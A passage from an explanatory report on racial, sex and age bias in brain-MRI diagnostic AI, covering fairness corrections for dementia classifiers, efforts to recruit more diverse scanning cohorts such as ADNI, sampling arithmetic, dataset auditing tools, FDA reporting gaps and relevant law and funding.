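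The evidence for dementia is weaker. *FairGen* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used 1,234 real two-dimensional brain slices from 150 OASIS participants to generate synthetic ones that balanced people under and over 75. Doctors chose between pairs of images to guide the generator towards realistic signs of dementia. With the synthetic slices added, a classifier's demographic parity score improved from 2.68 to 1.66, and a score based on sensitivity from 1.68 to 0.66 (lower is fairer for both). The two scores differ by exactly 1 for six of the seven methods compared, so they are not independent evidence. The team also reweighted the classifier's training data, which may account for some of the improvement.

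Adding synthetic images from an ordinary generator made both scores slightly worse. When experts compared generated brain slices with real ones, they chose the generated slice as the better match for the disease in only 25 per cent of pairs, compared with 85 per cent for skin images. This may be because dementia is hard to judge from a single slice, or because the generated scans show the disease poorly.

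Developers often check synthetic scans with another network, which can mislead them. In *Synthetic Ground Truth Counterfactuals for Comprehensive Evaluation of Causal Generative Models*, Stanley, Vigneshwaran and colleagues used two generators to add a known change to simulated brains, so they could compare the output with the correct result. One generator, MACAW, also altered other parts of the brain, especially when the anatomy was unusual. The other, HVAE, was more precise, yet the checking network accepted only 84 per cent of its images, compared with 98 per cent of MACAW's. If scans of under-represented patients differ from most of those a generator was trained on, it may produce its worst images for these patients, whom the synthetic scans are meant to help.

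Generating brain measurements is easier than generating whole scans. *Generative models of MRI-derived neuroimaging features and associated dataset of 18,000 samples* (2024) reports that adding synthetic healthy people to ADNI training data improved detection of mild cognitive impairment and Alzheimer's disease, although the gains shrank as more were added. This helps when healthy volunteers are scarce, but the experiment did not test whether accuracy became more equal between groups.

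### Tests on dementia diagnosis

Two studies have tried to correct racial and ethnic gaps in dementia classification. *Addressing AI Bias in MRI‐Based Dementia Classification Among Hispanic Individuals* used NACC data from 2,541 White and 249 Hispanic participants. One of its methods, kernel mean matching, weights the people in the training set so that their brain measurements resemble those of the target group. The method needs scans but not diagnoses from the target group, and it assumes that the same measurements imply the same chance of dementia in both groups.

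With kernel mean matching, balanced accuracy differed between White and Hispanic participants by 6 percentage points after training on White participants and by 1.5 after training on Hispanic participants. Correlation removal reduced the difference to 4 points after training on both groups, and raised overall accuracy by 0.8 points. This rise suggests that a sharp drop in accuracy for White participants was not the only reason the difference shrank. Even with all 249 Hispanic participants as test cases, the margin of error for their balanced accuracy would be about 5 points, so the study has too few of them to rank the two methods reliably.

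Ho and colleagues compared both methods with RegAlign, their own form of domain adaptation. RegAlign trains on the larger group, giving extra weight to people who are hard to classify, and adds a few diagnosed people from the smaller group. It also aligns the two groups' features separately for patients and for healthy people, which avoids the mistake in the hippocampus example. They report that RegAlign substantially reduced the gaps, especially between White and Hispanic participants. This is the most relevant result for dementia so far, though a smaller gap alone does not show how much Hispanic patients gained.

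*Gender bias in the diagnosis of Alzheimer's Disease* (Neufang, Akhrif and Beyan, 2026) tested five corrections for sex imbalance on 600 ADNI participants with mild cognitive impairment and 157 with Alzheimer's disease. The models used cognitive test results as well as brain volumes. Adversarial training, the best-known of the five corrections, reached a balanced accuracy of 88.9 per cent, compared with 88.3 per cent for an uncorrected model, but the higher figure came from the most favourable of 100 runs from different random starting points.

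Another correction, which adjusts the measurements to make the sexes more alike, raised the accuracy of a simple model from 85.2 to 88.1 per cent. It corrected the diagnoses of three women and five men, so both sexes benefited. However, the model was already almost perfectly balanced before the correction. Neufang and colleagues also report that correction improved the ratio between the sexes' rates of positive outcomes in the dataset from 1.167 to 0.823. A ratio of 1 would mean equal rates, and 0.823 is proportionally slightly further from 1 than 1.167 is (1 / 0.823 is 1.215), so the correction reversed the imbalance instead of removing it.

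### Models and thresholds that use race

Several of these methods produce a model for one racial group. To use such a model, a clinic would have to choose it based on the patient's recorded race, or enter race as an input to the model.

The argument for accounting for race in a diagnostic model is that it can improve accuracy. If brain measurements relate to disease differently in two groups, a single rule fits the smaller group badly. Ignoring race also does not guarantee equal treatment. Ho and colleagues cite colorectal cancer models that did not account for ethnicity and had higher false alarm rates for Hispanic and Asian patients. A network can often detect race from a scan, so leaving race out of the inputs may only make its influence harder to see.

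The argument against race-specific models is that race is a poor stand-in for whatever causes the difference. Broad categories such as "Asian" combine very different populations, and it would be unclear which model to use for patients with mixed or unrecorded ancestry. If the cause is schooling, neighbourhood or the scanner, a race-specific model would also be inaccurate for patients whose circumstances are unusual for their group. One reviewer of the *Supervised Domain Adaptation* study asks why race-specific models are preferable to one broadly representative model, or to modelling the social and technical causes directly.

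Training a separate model for each group can also create gaps in performance between groups. Stanley and colleagues did this with simulated brain images that contained nothing to distinguish the groups. The disease was more common in one group's training data, and that group's model was more likely to flag people as having it. The models' sensitivity differed by 23 percentage points and their false alarm rates by 19.

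Setting a separate threshold for each group is a smaller step, because the same model still scores everyone. It works well if one group's scores are lower for patients and healthy people alike, but less well if the disease is harder to detect in that group. Suppose healthy people's scores follow the same bell curve in both groups, and patients score 2 standard deviations higher in group A but only 1.5 higher in group B. A shared threshold 1 standard deviation above the healthy average catches 84 per cent of patients in group A and 69 per cent in group B, with false alarms for 16 per cent of healthy people in each. Lowering group B's threshold to 0.5 raises its sensitivity to 84 per cent, but also raises its false alarms to 31 per cent. The extra false alarms may be acceptable if a positive result leads to a harmless follow-up test, but may not be if it leads to a risky treatment.

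The National Football League's settlement of brain injury claims shows a risk of adjusting for race in dementia assessment. The settlement allowed cognitive tests to be scored on the assumption that Black former players had started from a lower average level than White ones. When this assumption was applied, a Black player needed a worse score to qualify for a dementia payment. The league agreed in 2021 to end the practice. The adjustment reflected differences in average test scores, but it treated the effects of unequal schooling and living conditions as normal for Black players.

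A clinic can avoid some of these problems by adapting a model to its own patients as a whole. It would need scans and reliable diagnoses from a sample of them, but would not have to sort anyone by race. Adapting the model this way would correct for the clinic's scanner and for how common the disease is there. It would not protect a group that is also scarce at the clinic, so the clinic would still have to record race to check the results.

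## Building more representative datasets

Reweighting, harmonisation and synthetic scans can add little information about people who hardly appear in the data, so some projects have tried to recruit and scan more of them. The best-documented attempt, in the Alzheimer's Disease Neuroimaging Initiative (ADNI), quickly changed the racial and ethnic mix of new volunteers but brought in few people who had dementia or little schooling.

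### ADNI's diversity taskforce

*Tackling a Major Deficiency of Diversity in Alzheimer's Disease Therapeutic Trials* describes ADNI's earlier efforts to diversify, which included a registry for Latino volunteers and television campaigns with B. Smith, a Black former model and restaurateur who had Alzheimer's disease. In July 2020, ADNI3 set up a taskforce to go further. *A Protocol for the Inclusion of Minoritized Persons in Alzheimer Disease Research* (Okonkwo, Rivera Mindt and colleagues, 2024) reports the results from the 13 participating sites.

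Site staff gave talks at senior centres and local clinics, ran stalls at health fairs and appeared on local radio and television. For each site, a marketing agency designed Facebook and Instagram advertisements aimed at older Black or Latino adults, and an outside advisory board commented on the advertisements. ADNI3 also changed its protocol. The table compares the people who joined at these 13 sites before and during the programme.

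| | June 2017 to March 2020 | January 2021 to July 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| People enrolled | 165 | 91 |
| Black | 10 (6.1%) | 55 (60.4%) |
| Latino | 13 (7.9%) | 22 (24.2%) |
| Asian | 10 (6.1%) | 8 (8.8%) |
| White | 129 (78.2%) | 5 (5.5%) |
| 12 years of education or fewer | 19 (11.5%) | 7 (7.7%) |
| Alzheimer's dementia | 17 (10.3%) | 5 (5.5%) |
| Median age | 71.8 | 65.6 |

Enrolment from under-represented racial and ethnic groups rose from 1.11 to 4.08 people a month during the programme. Total enrolment fell slightly, from about five people a month, as White enrolment almost stopped. The sites had apparently given most of their places to the groups they wanted to reach, so the increase reflects that decision as well as the success of the outreach. There were also no comparison sites, and the first months of the pandemic fell between the two periods.

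The new volunteers were younger than the earlier ones, and only five had dementia. This limits the value of their data for training a diagnostic model, which needs patients as well as healthy people. Also, if most of a cohort's Black participants are healthy 65-year-olds and most of its patients are older White people, a model trained on the cohort could use race and age to predict the diagnosis instead of signs of disease.

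### Local events and online advertisements

The taskforce also produced a rare comparison of recruitment methods. The sites counted 98 enrolled participants, slightly more than the central database recorded. Local outreach brought in 73 of them, online advertising 23 and other routes two. This fits evidence from the preclinical Alzheimer's trial described earlier, in which Black, Hispanic and Asian volunteers tended to come through local recruitment. Okonkwo and colleagues cite another study in which in-person efforts recruited Black participants more successfully than social media did.

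The advertisements reached far more people, but nearly all of them dropped out along the way:

| Stage of online recruitment | People or clicks |
|---|---|
| Saw an advertisement | 795,715 |
| Clicked on a link (total clicks) | 25,833 |
| Left contact details | 2,726 |
| Completed the eligibility form | 2,079 |
| Appeared eligible | 1,289 |
| Had a screening visit at a site | 41 |
| Enrolled | 23 |

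Only about 3 per cent of the people who appeared eligible had a screening visit. A better advertisement would do little about that loss, but more staff to call people back, or appointments at easier times, might help. The advertising cost $124,732, or about $5,400 for each person it enrolled, excluding staff time. Local events brought in more people, but Okonkwo and colleagues do not give the cost of local outreach, so it was not necessarily cheaper. The researchers did not randomly assign volunteers to a recruitment method, and a person who met a recruiter at a health fair may already have seen an advertisement.

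The eligibility form also gives an idea of how many people an MRI study loses to implants. Of the 2,079 people who completed it, 289 (14 per cent) reported a pacemaker, another implant or metal in the body. By comparison, UK Biobank turned away 2 per cent on arrival.

### Broader eligibility, payment and language in ADNI4

ADNI4, which enrolled its first participant in July 2023, extended this approach. *The Alzheimer's Disease Neuroimaging Initiative‐4 (ADNI‐4) Engagement Core* describes the changes:

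- People with vascular disease and some other illnesses can join more easily. Staff can also relax some criteria for anyone who has lived in a poor neighbourhood for at least eight years.
- A lumbar puncture, which draws fluid from the lower back through a needle, is now optional.
- Each participant still needs a study partner who knows them well, but two hours of contact a week is enough and the partner can give information remotely.
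- ADNI pays study partners as well as participants, and offers more consistent help with transport.
- Approved sites can test people in Spanish.

Seven ADNI4 "hub" sites receive funding for a full-time community worker and up to $10,000 a year for local partnerships. In return, each agrees to enrol at least ten people a year from under-represented groups, which in this study include people with 12 or fewer years of education and people from rural areas.

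By 11 April 2024, 35 new people had joined ADNI4, and 21 of them (60 per cent) were from an under-represented group. The target is at least 50 per cent, but with so few people the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 44 to 74 per cent. Eighteen of the 35 were from minority racial or ethnic groups, and three of those 18 had dementia. Five had 12 years of education or fewer, and nobody came from a rural area.

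At the hubs, 14 of 21 recruits were from under-represented groups, compared with 7 of 14 elsewhere. The difference of 17 percentage points has a margin of error of about 33 points. ADNI also chose the hubs partly for their local populations and their record of recruiting these groups, so they might have done better than other sites even without the money.

Even if ADNI4 meets its target, the cohort as a whole will change more slowly, because it keeps several hundred volunteers from earlier phases. If half of 750 new participants and a fifth of 750 returning participants are from under-represented groups, the overall share will be 35 per cent.

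ADNI4 introduced payment for partners, easier transport and broader eligibility together, so these results cannot show which change mattered. ADNI3 offers some evidence on eligibility. The share of under-represented volunteers whom its 13 sites excluded after screening fell from 26.0 per cent (13 of 50) to 15.6 per cent (20 of 128), though this could be due to chance. To measure the effect of transport or payment, ADNI could introduce it at a randomly chosen half of its sites and at the rest a year later.

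Testing in Spanish depends on finding bilingual staff. By April 2024, eleven sites had applied for approval to test in Spanish, and ADNI had turned down three because they had neither a bilingual neuropsychologist nor a bilingual test administrator.

Recruiting people with little schooling has proved harder than recruiting people from minority groups. ADNI4's online recruitment gave priority to both, but in the early results reported in *The ADNI4 Digital Study*, 45 per cent of participants were from minority groups and only 4 per cent had 12 years of education or fewer. Recruiting through websites and online tests may favour people with more schooling.

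Recruitment also depends on where the sites are. According to *Digital marketing for increasing participant diversity in ADNI4*, most of the first sites to use the new advertisements were in less diverse areas than other ADNI sites. Advertisements run where a site is ready to enrol people, so the campaign could not begin in the places with the most potential volunteers from under-represented groups.

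### Cohorts designed around particular groups

Another approach is to decide at the start which groups a study will recruit. Lim and colleagues list several such American cohorts, including the Health & Aging Brain among Latino Elders study. The Health and Aging Brain Study – Health Disparities (HABS-HD) grew out of that project and recruits Black, Hispanic and non-Hispanic White older adults in Texas. HABS-HD has no earlier enrolment rate to improve on, so researchers cannot measure its success as they do ADNI's. It does let them compare groups scanned under one protocol, whereas adding a specialised cohort to ADNI would mix differences between groups with differences between scanners.

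The ABCD study recruited through schools to reach families who might never contact a research hospital. This worked fairly well for race and ethnicity. About 52 per cent of the children who enrolled were White, 20 per cent Hispanic and 15 per cent Black, which is close to the make-up of American children. No institution reaches 70-year-olds in the same way, and a memory clinic sees only people who have sought help and obtained a referral. Good recruitment is also not enough, because participants can be excluded later. As described earlier, fewer than half of the Black children had complete data and passed the first quality checks.

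The CARE registry lists Asian American, Native Hawaiian and Pacific Islander adults who are willing to volunteer for other studies. It enrolled 10,133 people between October 2020 and January 2024, according to *Enhancing participation in research for Asian American, Native Hawaiian, and Pacific Islander*. People could join online, by phone or in person, and the survey was available in English, Chinese, Hindi, Korean, Samoan and Vietnamese. The registry includes 3,373 people aged 65 or over, whereas ADNI has had only about 65 Asian participants in its history. The registry does not hold brain scans, and many of its members may not want a scan. Of those who reported symptoms of dementia, 96 per cent were born abroad, so a study that tests people only in English would probably lose many of them.

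The largest effort that Singhal and colleagues describe outside North America and Europe combined recordings of resting brain activity from more than 5,300 people in 15 countries, including several in Latin America. Just over half had functional MRI, and the rest had EEG. Moguilner and colleagues used the data to estimate people's age. The gap between estimated and actual age was larger in the Latin American cohorts than in the European ones. People in Latin America may age faster because of illness or hardship, or the model may fit their data less well. Countries also differ in equipment, which makes these explanations hard to separate.

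*Barriers and facilitators to recruitment, engagement, and retention of underrepresented populations*, a review of dementia prevention research, found that more than 90 per cent of the studies took place in the United States. About 43 per cent concerned Black participants, and only one study covered British South Asians. A memory clinic in Bradford or Leicester therefore has little evidence about which recruitment methods would work for its own patients.

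### How the African datasets were made

BraTS-Africa and the Nigerian dementia dataset were cheaper to build because their scans came from local imaging centres. Patients therefore did not have to travel to a research hospital, and the images reflect the equipment that local doctors use.

BraTS-Africa has grown to 146 patients, 95 with gliomas and 51 with other tumours. For each patient, the dataset includes four kinds of MRI image, one of them taken after an injection of contrast dye, and outlines of the tumour and its parts. The scans come from several centres with different protocols and image quality. According to Mouheb and colleagues, the dataset does not report age or sex, so researchers cannot use it to check whether a model works equally well for African men and women, or to compare African and European patients of the same age.

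The organisers also release the scans after aligning them, removing the skull and resampling them to a common resolution. This saves researchers work and helps protect patients' privacy, because a scan that includes the face can identify someone. However, it prevents researchers from testing whether the standard preparation steps work on low-resolution scans. A hospital that wanted to use a tumour model would have to carry out those steps itself.

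The Nigerian dementia dataset records age and sex. The version that Mouheb and colleagues used has T1 scans of 23 people with dementia and 27 healthy people, and 22 of the 50 are female. It mainly lacks healthy older people, so a model can do well by estimating age. Adding patients would not solve this. Thirty scans of healthy Nigerians in their sixties and seventies, taken at the same centres as the patients' scans, would probably improve the dataset more than a hundred more scans of people with dementia.

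### How many scans to take from each group

Researchers who can afford a fixed number of scans have to choose between copying the population's proportions and deliberately including more people from a small group. Suppose they want to test a model on 1,000 patients with Alzheimer's disease, and group B accounts for 10 per cent of all such patients. If the model's true sensitivity is 85 per cent in both groups, the 95 per cent margin of error for a group with n patients is approximately:

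margin = 1.96 × √(0.85 × 0.15 / n)

With proportional sampling, group B has 100 patients and a margin of 7.0 percentage points. The table compares this with two alternatives.

| Patients from A and B | Margin for A | Margin for B | Margin for the gap between A and B | Margin for all patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 900 and 100 | ±2.3 | ±7.0 | ±7.4 | ±2.2 |
| 700 and 300 | ±2.6 | ±4.0 | ±4.8 | ±2.4 |
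| 500 and 500 | ±3.1 | ±3.1 | ±4.4 | ±2.8 |

Moving 200 places from group A to group B, which gives a sample of 700 and 300, makes the estimate for group B much more precise and hardly affects the estimate for all patients. Moving another 200, which gives 500 and 500, improves the group B estimate much less and reduces the precision of the overall estimate more. For the overall estimate, the first sample is about as precise as 840 patients sampled proportionally, and the second about as precise as 610.

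The last column assumes that the team weights the results by each group's share of the population. Weighting matters if the model is more accurate for one group than the other. If sensitivity is 88 per cent in group A and 78 per cent in group B, the true sensitivity across all patients is 87 per cent. A team that sampled the groups equally and did not weight the results would report 83 per cent.

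Oversampling also becomes less attractive as the number of groups rises. Dividing 1,000 patients equally among ten groups gives each group 100 patients and a margin of 7.0 points again. People from a small group may cost more to recruit, too. If each patient in group B costs twice as much as one in group A, the sample of 700 and 300 costs 18 per cent more than the proportional one, so a team with a fixed budget would have to recruit fewer patients overall.

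These figures are for a test set, which must include patients from a group to measure the model's accuracy for that group. Oversampling a group in a training set helps only if its scans contain useful information that the model doesn't learn from other people's scans.

### Consent, privacy and control of the data

A person who agrees to a scan for a memory study has not necessarily agreed to let companies train commercial software on it. For communities with reasons to distrust researchers, the terms of later use may matter as much as payment. ADNI4 pays a board of community members and scientists to advise on recruitment and on how to share findings. Participants can also choose to learn their amyloid scan results, so they receive something besides money.

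Members of small groups are harder to keep anonymous. Only one of the 91 people who joined ADNI3 during the taskforce's work was in the category "other". If a table broke that category down by age, sex, diagnosis and city, the person's neighbours might recognise them. Kam and colleagues therefore recommend publishing demographic information only as totals for the whole sample. These totals show who is in a dataset, but to check a model's accuracy by race, researchers must be able to link each scan to its demographic record. A dataset can allow this by giving the records only to approved users who agree not to identify anyone.

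Hospitals may also want to keep control of their scans. Kam and colleagues suggest federated learning, in which each hospital trains a copy of a model on its own scans and shares only the updated parameters. A clinic in Lagos could use this method to adapt a model to its own patients without sending their images abroad, but it would need computers and staff.

Open datasets are also harder for some researchers to use than for others. The raw ABCD data take up about 1.35 gigabytes per child, or 13.5 terabytes for 10,000 children. Some datasets require a partner institution or charge for large transfers, and Kam and colleagues also cite unreliable electricity and internet connections as obstacles. A Nigerian hospital could contribute scans to an international dataset and still struggle to use it. Small foundation grants can pay for a pilot study but rarely for a large cohort.

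### Documentation of datasets and medical devices

Better records would help even where nobody can afford more scans. An international group of researchers, patients and other experts agreed on the STANDING Together recommendations (2024), the most detailed attempt to specify what those records should contain. Under these voluntary recommendations, people who create a health dataset should state who is in it, who is missing and why, and how they recorded characteristics such as race. Developers should also identify groups that a model might harm and test its performance in them. Following the recommendations for BraTS-Africa would at least mean explaining why the dataset lacks age and sex.

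Finished products have the same gap. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* (Lin, Jain and colleagues, 2025) examined the public summaries for 691 AI devices that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) cleared between 1995 and July 2023. Only 31 summaries described the demographic make-up of the people studied; the rest are the 95.5 per cent cited earlier. Sixty reported performance separately for at least one kind of subgroup, most often by sex, and 17 by race or ethnicity. About three quarters of the devices were for radiology in general, so the figures are not specific to brain scans. Manufacturers may also have collected information that the summaries leave out.

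One reason is that the FDA cleared 668 of the 691 devices as substantially equivalent to an existing device, a process that does not require independent clinical evidence for every new product.

Reporting has since improved. Lin and colleagues found that 2.5 per cent of the older devices had a subgroup assessment, compared with 19.3 per cent of those cleared from 2021 onwards. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* covers 168 devices from 2024, of which 45.8 per cent reported sex, race or ethnicity and 15.5 per cent reported race or ethnicity. The 15.5 per cent is the closest comparison with the older group's 4.5 per cent, because all 31 devices counted in that earlier figure had reported the share of minority participants.

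Few published studies of commercial AI radiology products report accuracy by demographic group. *The current state of demographic subgroup reporting for commercially available AI* (Walston, Takita and colleagues, 2026) examined 545 studies that tested 252 products. Of these studies, 392 gave the number of patients by sex, age group or race, but only 77 gave both those numbers and the product's accuracy in the groups, and only eight did so for race or ethnicity. Among the 117 studies of brain products, ten reported accuracy for any subgroup. Neither more recent studies nor those without company funding were significantly more likely to report subgroup accuracy.

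Walston and colleagues also calculated how much lower a product's sensitivity could be for one group than for patients overall. If a product detects 84 per cent of all patients and women are 47 per cent of them, its sensitivity for women could be as low as 66 per cent. For a group that makes up 14 per cent of patients, it could be zero. These are extreme cases in which every missed patient belongs to one group, which is unlikely with any real product.

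AuntMinnie's *Most FDA-cleared AI medical devices not tested on patient outcomes* describes a proposal from a team at MIT Critical Data to require demographic reporting and testing on diverse datasets before clearance. Until these are required, the team advises hospitals to ask sellers who was excluded from the validation study and whether its participants resemble the hospital's own patients.

### Auditing a dataset before training

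Where a dataset records its participants' characteristics, software can look for possible shortcuts before anyone trains a diagnostic model. *Detecting Dataset Bias in Medical AI* (Drenkow, Pavlak and colleagues, 2025) describes G-AUDIT, a tool that researchers at Johns Hopkins University developed with the FDA. It calculates two scores for each recorded characteristic. Utility measures how much the characteristic reveals about the diagnosis in that dataset. Detectability measures how well a model can work out the characteristic from the images or records. A characteristic that scores high on both is a likely shortcut.

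In a collection of 25,331 skin images, the year of the image and its height and width in pixels had the highest combined scores. Image size has nothing to do with cancer, but it can reveal which camera or clinic produced the picture, and some clinics see more cancer than others. The team estimates that relying on such a shortcut could, in the worst case, lower a model's AUC by about 0.2 when the shortcut is no longer linked to cancer.

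Drenkow and colleagues tested the tool on skin images, doctors' notes and intensive-care records, but not on brain scans. The earlier results suggest that age would have high utility in the Nigerian dementia data, because the patients are decades older than the healthy people, and high detectability, because ageing changes the brain. They also suggest that sex would have low utility in ADNI, because it reveals little about the diagnosis, although it is easy to detect.

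A low utility score does not mean that a model will work equally well for everyone. Skin colour had a utility of 0.000 in the skin images, so it did not help to predict cancer in that dataset. A model could still miss more cancers on dark skin if few of its training images showed dark skin. Likewise, if a disease is equally common in every group in a brain imaging dataset, G-AUDIT will find no shortcut through race, even if only 5 per cent of the patients are Black.

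The tool can also flag one characteristic when another is involved. In two of three tasks using doctors' notes, the medical specialty had higher utility than the patient's race or sex. But about 95 per cent of the patients in the paediatric notes were Black, so a model that relied on specialty could still treat racial groups differently. Audits also cannot examine characteristics missing from the records, such as age in BraTS-Africa.

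In *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases*, Gulamali, Sawant and colleagues (2025) propose AEquity, a measure that can help address the scarcity of data. It uses learning curves, which track how a model's performance changes as it receives more data. More scans from a group should help if its curve is still rising steeply, but if the curve is flat, money might be better spent on checking the diagnoses or improving the images.

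### Law and research funding

The European Union's AI Act will make some of this compulsory. Article 10 requires the data behind high-risk systems to be relevant and "sufficiently representative" for the systems' intended purpose, and to suit the place and setting where they will be used. Much diagnostic software counts as high-risk because it is a medical device that needs an outside assessment. As passed in 2024, the Act also let developers use sensitive information such as race to detect and correct bias, under strict conditions. It does not set a minimum number of patients for any group, so regulators will have to decide what "sufficiently" means for a brain scan model.

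These duties have not yet taken effect. An amendment in force since July 2026 postponed the high-risk rules to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026). The later date applies to AI in products that already have their own safety laws, such as medical devices.

Funders can act sooner than regulators because they can attach conditions to grants. Kam and colleagues reported in 2024 that the Canadian Institutes of Health Research required applicants to describe how they would recruit a diverse sample. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which helps fund ADNI and ABCD, asked for participants' race and ethnicity in grant applications and progress reports.

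American policy changed direction on 20 January 2025, when President Trump signed Executive Order 14151. It directed federal agencies to end diversity, equity and inclusion programmes and "equity-related" grants as far as the law allowed. The NIH cancelled many research grants that year, and in August the Supreme Court, in *NIH v. American Public Health Association*, let it withhold the money while the legal dispute continued. The NIH Revitalization Act of 1993, which an executive order cannot repeal, still requires NIH-funded clinical research to include women and members of minority groups, but it does not guarantee money for community workers, transport or Spanish-speaking staff. The ADNI4 enrolment figures above end nine months before the order, so they cannot show whether recruitment has slowed since.
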